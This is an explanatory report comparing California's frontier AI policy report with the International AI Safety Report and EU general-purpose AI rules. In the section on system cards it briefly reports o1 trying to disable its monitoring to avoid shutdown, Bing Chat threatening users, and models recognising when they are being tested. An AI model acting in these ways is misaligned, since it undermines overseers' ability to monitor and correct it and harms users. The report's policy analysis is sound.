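# The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compared with the International AI Safety Report and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

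## What are the three documents, and what was each written to do?

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises the US state of California on how to govern the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, and a group of scholars, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published the final version on 17 June 2025. California's AI policy matters well outside the state because much of the industry is there. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the state has 32 of the world's 50 leading generative AI companies.

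The working group based its account of what AI can do and what might go wrong largely on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by an international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group often used the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as an example of existing regulation. The Act's companion, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, came out about three weeks after the California report.

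All three documents cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The working group calls them foundation models. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, so the models that qualify change. In March 2025 the group's examples included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

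### The California report

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a safety bill for the largest AI models, those that cost at least $100 million to develop. According to Silicon Republic's *California governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, developers would have had to test these models for safety, guard against misuse, monitor them after release and provide an emergency stop. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the bill was meant to protect the public from AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, from chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and from automated crime.

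Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of use, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions. In the veto message, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he also refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wanted evidence of where the technology was heading before the state wrote rules for it, but added that California would not give up its responsibility to act.

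The same day he turned to three people for help with that analysis. They became the working group's co-leads:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley

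Li, one of the three co-leads, had publicly criticised the vetoed bill, SB 1047, as Engadget noted, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that it does not argue for or against any particular legislation. Its lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who also worked on the Bengio report, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. The author list has 23 people, including the co-leads, five senior advisers and thirteen other contributors. All took part as independent scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

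The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments by 8 April. It received more than 60 submissions, with academics, businesses and civil society organisations each sending at least a quarter of them. In response, the group added new evidence on risks, said more about how state policy fits with federal policy, and strengthened its criticism of rules that select models by training computation alone. It also printed a summary of criticisms, many of which it disagreed with.

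One of those criticisms concerned the history behind the group's motto, "trust but verify". The group had studied industries that knew more about the risks of their products than they told the public. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, even though their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues draw two lessons from this. Policy should make use of what developers know, because they understand their own technology best. But developers also have commercial reasons to play down risks, so somebody independent has to be able to verify their claims. Several commenters found the comparison unfair, since AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testers. The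 group answered that it did not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, and that it was too early to know whether developers would keep their public commitments. That answer is reasonable, but it could have added that developers hold information others lack, which is reason enough to check their claims even if their motives are good.

The advice itself takes the form of eight principles. In plain words:

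1. Weigh the benefits of AI against its material risks, and aim each measure at a specific problem.
2. Use many kinds of evidence. Harms that have already happened count, but so do modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with past technologies.
3. Make good choices early, because they are hard to undo. The internet's first engineers designed it for a small, trusted community, and some of the resulting security gaps are still there.
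4. Set up incentives so that companies publish what they know, consumers get protection, and developers with the best safety practices get credit for them.
5. Require more openness, since AI companies have not settled on norms of their own.
6. Protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and put information before the public.
7. Collect reports of harm after models are in use, and let existing regulators act on them before creating new powers.
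8. Choose the thresholds that decide who must comply according to what the rule is for, and keep them easy to change.

The California report's principles are not binding. The report describes them as something state officials "could consider" when they write laws, and it leaves most of the drafting to those officials. It does not list offences, set penalties or give a final definition of a reportable incident. It also leaves out some large subjects, including the effect of AI on labour and the environmental impact of data centres, because the group interpreted Newsom's request as a question about governing frontier models.

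### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's review came out of an international summit on AI safety that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, lists an international advisory panel and a regular "State of the Science" report among the summit's results. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The California working group uses that older title for the whole project, which can confuse readers looking for the source.

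The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025. Its 96 contributing experts included an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations. The British government supplied staff and agreed that the scientists should have complete independence, so the writers, led by the chair, had the final say over the text. They set out to answer three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks.

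A second edition of the International AI Safety Report followed in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer discusses bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impact (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 panel included a US nominee from the Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries.

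As a rule, both editions of the International AI Safety Report make no specific policy recommendations, but they can describe existing policy. For example, the report notes that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks (documents explaining how a developer will manage severe risks) in 2025. It also notes that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some such practices law, but doesn't advise other governments to do the same.

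The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt useless measures, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. It leaves the choice to policymakers. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy quotes the same passage but also recommends policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules and incident reporting.

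### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI. A separate chapter sets out two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, which apply to "providers", the companies that put such models on the European market.

The lower tier covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a provider has to:

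- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

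Systemic risk also determines which models fall into the upper tier. The Act defines it as a risk that comes from the most powerful capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely, with a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for harms that follow from the widespread use of AI, such as disruption of the labour market. Under Article 55, the provider of an upper-tier model must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

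The Code of Practice was written to spell out what these broad duties require, such as how much testing is enough and what belongs in the documentation. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

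Signing the Code is voluntary and affects only how a company proves that it has met the underlying duties, which are compulsory either way. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, unless it follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Such a standard carries more legal weight than the Code because following it gives a company a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. The Code is meant to serve until one is published. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

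The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley Park agree to a regular scientific report |
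| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and turns to Li, Cuéllar and Chayes |
| January 2025 | Bengio's team publishes its first full edition |
| 18 March 2025 | The California working group publishes its draft |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives the final Code of Practice |
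| 2 August 2025 | The EU duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| February 2026 | Bengio's team publishes its second edition |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce those duties |

The California working group could respond to the AI Act, which had been law for almost a year, but not to the finished Code. Article 56 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for codes of practice. If the Code had met that deadline, it would have preceded the California report by six weeks. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three drafts that were already available, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Yet the California report, which cites the Act on transparency, whistleblowers and thresholds, never names the Code. The closest it comes is citing the G7's International Code of Conduct, a separate document.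 Similarities between the working group's advice and the Code are therefore not evidence that the group borrowed from it.

### What can be compared with what

The two parts of the California report should be compared with different documents. Its short account of capabilities and risks is best compared with the International AI Safety Report, since both describe evidence. The January 2025 edition is the one to use when judging how well the working group used its source. The 2026 edition came out too late for the working group to use, but it can show how the evidence has changed.

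The California report's recommendations have no counterpart in the International AI Safety Report. They are better compared with the AI Act and the Code, which also address disclosure, testing, incident reporting and which models to cover. But this compares advice with law. A European duty may be more detailed than a Californian principle simply because companies have to be able to comply with it, and the omission of a subject from the California report doesn't mean the working group rejected it. The Californian law to compare with the EU's rules is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has been in force since January 2026.

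## Do the three rest on the same evidence and the same experts?

The California report takes most of its account of AI's capabilities and risks from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The EU AI Act cannot rest on that edition, because the Act became law the summer before. The Code of Practice came later, and several of its drafters had also worked on the two reports.

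### What California took from the International AI Safety Report

The working group borrowed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a possible future AI that matches or outperforms people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. It added that experts disagree on whether anyone can build AGI, when that might happen and how to measure it.

The list of current capabilities also comes from Bengio's team. According to Bommasani and colleagues, most experts agreed that models could help with small and medium-sized programming tasks, produce realistic images, converse fluently in several languages, and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science up to graduate level. Most also agreed that models did worse in unfamiliar situations, sometimes made false statements, and could not do useful household work as robots or carry out a programming or research project of several days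 on their own. Experts disagreed about whether future progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and there was some evidence for each view.

For risks, the group kept the international report's three categories. Malicious use means that somebody deliberately causes harm with a model. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI. The group then sorted some of these harms by the strength of the evidence:

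| Category | Established evidence of harm | Unclear but growing evidence | Listed but not sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material | AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks | Manipulation of public opinion, chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output, bias | Loss of control | |
| Systemic risks | Privacy violations | Large-scale effects on jobs | Market concentration, concentration of AI research, single points of failure, environmental harm, copyright infringement |

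Experts disagree most about the harms for which evidence is growing. Some think these are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months. The last column shows a weakness of the summary, which lists seven harms for policymakers without describing how good the evidence for them is.

### Policy that produces evidence

The working group also adopted the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk acting either too early or too late. Bengio's team faced a version of this problem itself. It stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which beat all earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including one that had seemed out of reach to Bengio until recently. He added a note warning that AI had become more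 capable since the team wrote its risk assessments.

The California group argues that a government can act usefully before the evidence is in by adopting rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure duties and incident reporting. With such rules, the state would find out sooner if the risks are large, and the rules would be a relatively small burden if they are not.

This eases the dilemma but does not remove it. A state with better information still has to decide when to make a developer delay or withdraw a model, and many reports of harm arrive only after something has gone wrong.

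Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made a similar argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, four months before the California report came out. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Uncertainty about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels, since people use them to find out what they are eating.

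The paper lists 15 process measures for AI, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Casper and colleagues argued against a movement that included some of the people behind the California report. They criticised Newsom's veto message and a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Li, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy".

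Their objection is that the available evidence is skewed:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in February 2023.
- **Some harms are hard to measure.** Developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but subtler biases remain in the associations it makes.
- **A good record may not predict a disaster.** The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

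These objections also apply to the International AI Safety Report, because a review cannot include research that nobody has done or results that companies have kept private.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Two of the five, Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had other affiliations, but did not name the companies. A later version in the journal *Science* names them. The California report lists its contributors only under universities and think tanks.

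The two sides agree more than this quarrel suggests. The California group cites Casper and colleagues alongside Bommasani's article when it recommends policies that produce evidence. The *Science* version, published in July 2025, added Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer as authors and focused on how policy can speed up the production of evidence. In Stanford HAI's interview about it, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani acknowledged that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation.

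They have not settled how much evidence a substantive rule should require. The 2024 article called for a high standard. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of understanding can count against such a rule, but do not think it has to be decisive.

### What California added

#### Historical cases

The working group's largest addition is a set of historical cases, starting with the internet. Researchers were already documenting computer crime in the 1970s. A 1976 article counted 339 cases from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the network's weaknesses remained, and the group counts this as a missed opportunity to build in safety early.

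Its estimate of what the missed opportunity costs today is confusing, because it gives "millions of dollars annually" for the United States but then puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

The tobacco case is about disclosure. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the first US regulation, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies lobbied against stronger warnings, and weak federal rules overrode efforts by states. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The group uses this case to argue that disclosing safety practices early can be in a company's own interest, because it reduces the company's exposure to lawsuits.

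The fossil-fuel case supports using forecasts as evidence. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, described a 25 per cent rise in carbon dioxide levels by 2000 as realistic. Governments therefore had reason to investigate before most of the damage occurred.

The group also gives examples of regulation that worked, including seat belts. The US government required them in new cars from 1968, and they now save thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. In 1984, 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

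#### What developers reported about their own models

The commenters who found the tobacco comparison unfair could have cited the California report itself. It quotes several system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model and what they found:

- OpenAI's system card for o1 reports a test in which an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, led the model to believe that it was under monitoring and would face shutdown if it acted on its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5 per cent of cases.
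- In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The working group adds that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, a figure from a separate study.
- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

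The comparison with tobacco companies is weak as an accusation of concealment, because those companies did not publish findings like these about cigarettes. It works better as a warning about relying on what companies choose to publish. Developers decide which tests to run and report, and they set the thresholds for what counts as dangerous. The working group relies on their figures, although its motto is "trust but verify". It cautions that the test results probably don't show an immediate risk.

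A bigger problem is that the group chose only cases in which the danger was real. It left out technologies whose feared harms never came, and regulations that did more damage than good. Its history can therefore show the harm done by acting too late, but not the harm done by acting too early, which is the other half of the evidence dilemma. Some commenters raised a related concern, that the group had described policy successes and neglected failures, and proposed more cases.

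#### Marginal risk

The group advises policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what society already faces from earlier technologies. This keeps them from blaming AI for old problems. If a model gives someone instructions for making a weapon that a search engine would also have provided, the marginal risk is small. The risk is larger if the model also helps with steps on which the person would otherwise have failed.

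But marginal risk is hard to estimate in advance, which makes it a convenient argument for delay. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. The California group stops short of that position and treats the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason to adopt policies that produce more evidence.

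By contrast, the EU Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that companies do not yet have good enough data to assess fully. Companies that sign the Code accept that they should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify such risks. Californian officials could also use projections of these trends, since the working group accepts modelling as evidence. But where data are missing, companies following the Code should look ahead for possible dangers, while officials applying the marginal-risk test should establish what risk AI adds.

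### How the 2026 edition changed the evidence

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report keeps the three risk categories but covers fewer risks within them. Of the six systemic risks in the 2025 edition, only labour market effects still have their own section. A new section covers risks to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. The second edition dropped bias and privacy, which were among the subjects with well-established evidence in 2025. Bengio and colleagues chose the narrower scope because uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and because other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, cover the broader effects.

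The International AI Safety Report also changed its wording of the evidence dilemma. The 2025 edition said that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition warns that they could be harmful, or that ineffective measures could become entrenched.

On several points, the new edition supports what the California report had added to the old one. It reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. It also finds that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. The working group had pointed to early evidence of this in June 2025. The finding on biological weapons is not fully independent confirmation, because it again depends on the companies' own testing.

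The evidence on capabilities had also changed. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

The edition covers research published before December 2025, and its capability figures are now out of date. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The edition's example of progress in mathematics was gold-medal performance on questions from a competition for school students, but AI has since solved some of the field's most famous open problems. Its statement that current systems lack the capabilities needed for a loss of control describes the models of 2025, so policymakers should check whether it holds for newer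 ones.

### Who worked on more than one document

The contributor lists overlap considerably. The names for the Code come from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), which lists the chairs and vice-chairs of its four working groups.

| Person | California report | International AI Safety Report | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
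| Rishi Bommasani | Lead writer | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright |
| Yoshua Bengio | Reviewed the draft | Chair, 2025 and 2026 | Chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Markus Anderljung | Reviewed the draft | Informal reviewer, 2026 | Vice-chair, governance |
| Anka Reuel | Writing and editing group | None listed | Vice-chair, governance |
| Scott Singer | Lead writer | Writer, 2026 | None listed |
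| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-lead | Informal reviewer, 2026 | None listed |
| Deborah Raji | Writing and editing group | Writer, 2025 | None listed |
| Percy Liang | Senior adviser | Senior adviser, 2025 | None listed |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | Senior adviser, 2025 | None listed |
| Marietje Schaake | None listed | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | Chair, governance |
| Daniel Privitera | None listed | Lead writer, 2025; adviser to the chair, 2026 | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation |

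Bommasani, Bengio and Anderljung contributed to all three projects. Their roles were very different, and someone who reviews a draft does not necessarily agree with the final text.

Of the California co-leads, only Cuéllar had a role in the International AI Safety Report, and that was after the California report came out. All three co-leads commented on the international report and the EU rules in the *Science* article, which they signed in a personal capacity. The article describes the international report as well placed to certify and synthesise evidence. It praises the AI Act's focus on giving safety information to governments, but argues that real accountability also requires informing the public. In the interview about the article, Bommasani called the international report "the starting point" for policymakers who want to make sense of the research.

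On capabilities and risks, agreement between the documents adds little to the weight of the International AI Safety Report itself. The California Report mostly summarises that report, so a claim that appears in both has not passed two independent checks.

On policy, the California report and the Code share fewer sources, but several people worked on both. Of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, Bommasani and Reuel helped to write the California report, and Bengio and Anderljung reviewed its draft. The California report does not cite the Code, but Bommasani and Reuel were drafting both in the same months, so ideas could easily have passed from one to the other.

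The overlap exists partly because few people know both the technology and the policy, and governments tend to ask the same ones. All three projects also took advice from outside. The Code's first consultation, for example, received 427 submissions. The EU's AI Office chose the Code's chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and their independence, including an absence of financial interests.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available, but argues that no established process exists for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. He says such a process must be open to the wider community of experts and free from outside pressure, and proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, organise one.

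His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts meet repeatedly, use fixed terms for degrees of uncertainty and record dissent. Four months earlier, the California report had described Bengio's project as an effort "to forge expert consensus". Bommasani's later description fits better because the contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, large and small.

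People who work together do not always reach the same conclusions. Casper and Bommasani were writers on both editions of the International AI Safety Report while they disagreed in public about evidence-based policy. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Bengio, Schaake and Matthias Samwald led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter with six vice-chairs. Reuel, a vice-chair of one of the groups responsible for the chapter, contributed both to a report that recommends judging marginal risk and to a Code that invokes the precautionary principle.

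## What would each have developers disclose, test and report?

The California report, the EU rules and SB 53 all call for disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They differ in who receives the information and how much developers may decide for themselves.

| Instrument | California report | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish data sources, safety and security practices, test results and patterns of use | Mostly documents for the AI Office and companies that build on the model; public summary of training data (Article 53; Code's safety chapter, Commitments 1, 7 and 10) | Public safety framework, and a public report with each new model |
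| Outside evaluation | Legal protection for independent researchers | Independent evaluators for most new upper-tier models (Code, Appendix 3.5) | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | EU Whistleblower Directive (Article 87); yearly notice to staff (Code, Commitment 8) | Special protection for risk staff, but not contractors |
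| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Serious incidents (Article 55), within 2 to 15 days (Code, Commitment 9) | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |

### Disclosure

The working group's case for disclosure starts from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies points for publishing particular facts about their models. Bommasani and colleagues cite these average scores for major developers in 2024:

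- 47 per cent for information about risks
- 34 per cent for training data
- 31 per cent for measures to reduce risks
- 15 per cent for downstream impact, meaning who uses the models and with what effect

The California Report calls for more transparency in five areas: how developers acquire data, manage safety, secure their models and test them before release, and what effects the models have after release. It says the public should know whether a developer paid its outside testers and whether it restricted what they could say. To learn about effects after release, it suggests collecting figures from the websites that host models, because developers often cannot track who runs the models they release openly.

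The California Report generally prefers disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources to look for it. It accepts that some information should go only to a government agency or a trusted auditor.

The EU relies more on unpublished documents, such as the documentation Article 53 requires for the AI Office and for companies that build on a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories with upper-tier models also notify the AI Office of their safety framework (Commitment 1) and send it a Model Report on each model's risks before putting the model on the market (Commitment 7). They publish summaries of both documents only "as necessary" (Commitment 10).

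The main exception is the public summary of training content. Developers must also have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' decisions to opt out of having their works mined. That policy need not be public, although the California report describes the Act as requiring public transparency about it.

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) follows the working group's preference for public disclosure. Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

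Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions. They also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

SB 53 covers safety, security and testing, but does not require developers to disclose where their data came from or how people use their models. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to document their training data. The two laws largely leave out downstream impact, the area where developers scored worst.

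SB 53 also leaves the quality of the disclosures to the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The public can read more under SB 53 than under the Code, but the EU regulator is entitled to more detail. The EU approach suits information that would help an attacker, though outsiders cannot easily tell whether the regulator uses what it receives.

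Disclosure has not improved since the working group reported. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Bommasani, Liang and Alexander Wan co-wrote the index and also worked on the California report.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, and it also covered different companies. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it had used for training, but it withheld both figures in 2025. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters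 such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code makes companies more open, since those that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### Outside evaluation

Developers test their own models and hire contractors to do the same. The California Report argues that developers also need testers with no commercial ties to them. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs, and their varied backgrounds help them notice problems that developers overlook.

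Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so outside researchers who demonstrate a flaw could lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise of legal protection for research done in good faith. Computer security researchers already have similar protections. The California Report supports the idea and also calls for a system for passing on what researchers find, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

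The EU Code focuses more on evaluators whom the developer engages. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their upper-tier models, but does not require outside evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories should engage independent external evaluators for each new model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. Evaluators should get enough access, information and computing power to do the job, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days.

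The Code also contains a limited safe harbour. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give selected independent evaluators free access to their models after release and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. The working group's proposal would also protect researchers the company had not selected.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It requires neither outside evaluators nor a safe harbour, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no third parties were involved.

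An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030. Legislators added the requirement to carry out the working group's recommendation on outside assessment, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They had removed it by September 2025, and the committee's later analysis attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028.

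These audits would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols. That is useful, but an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without finding out whether the tests were any good. The independent researchers the working group wants to protect would look for flaws in the models themselves.

### Whistleblower protection

Laws that protect whistleblowers often apply only to people who report violations of the law. But a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a serious danger without breaking any law. The California Report therefore suggests that policymakers consider protecting a wider range of reports made in good faith. It also discusses covering contractors, which would make companies more accountable but increase their administrative costs.

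SB 53 closes the first gap in two ways. It protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. It also requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, so violating a framework now breaks the law, and an employee can report it.

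This special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

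Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Employees outside the risk team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but they do not get the bill's special protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. The Directive protects contractors as well as employees, but only for reporting breaches of EU law. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories also promise not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy annually. The EU therefore protects more kinds of worker by law, while SB 53 gives a smaller group clearer protection for reporting dangers that are not yet illegal.

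### Incident reporting

The California Report models its proposal for incident reporting on the systems that collect reports of vaccine side effects and car defects. Developers would have to report incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable harms would be short at first, because systems with broad criteria have collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. Officials would review the reports regularly and expand the list if they found new kinds of harm. They would also pass reports to the agencies that know the relevant field.

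The California Report acknowledges that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and that reviewing reports costs money. The US government estimates that its mandatory cyber-incident reporting system will cost billions of dollars over ten years.

The California Report is less convincing when it suggests considering an exemption from mandatory reporting for developers that test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. Incident reporting is meant to find harms that testing missed, so a developer that tested carefully may still have something important to report.

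SB 53 adopts much of the design. Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services, members of the public may do so, and the office can pass reports to other agencies. From 2027 it will publish anonymised findings every year. The deadlines differ from those in the Code:

| What has happened | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate category |
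| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | 15 days, but only for unauthorised access, tampering or theft that leads to death or injury |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it follows from such a breach, loss of control of a model or a catastrophic risk |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, for injuries with the same causes or other harm from a catastrophic risk |
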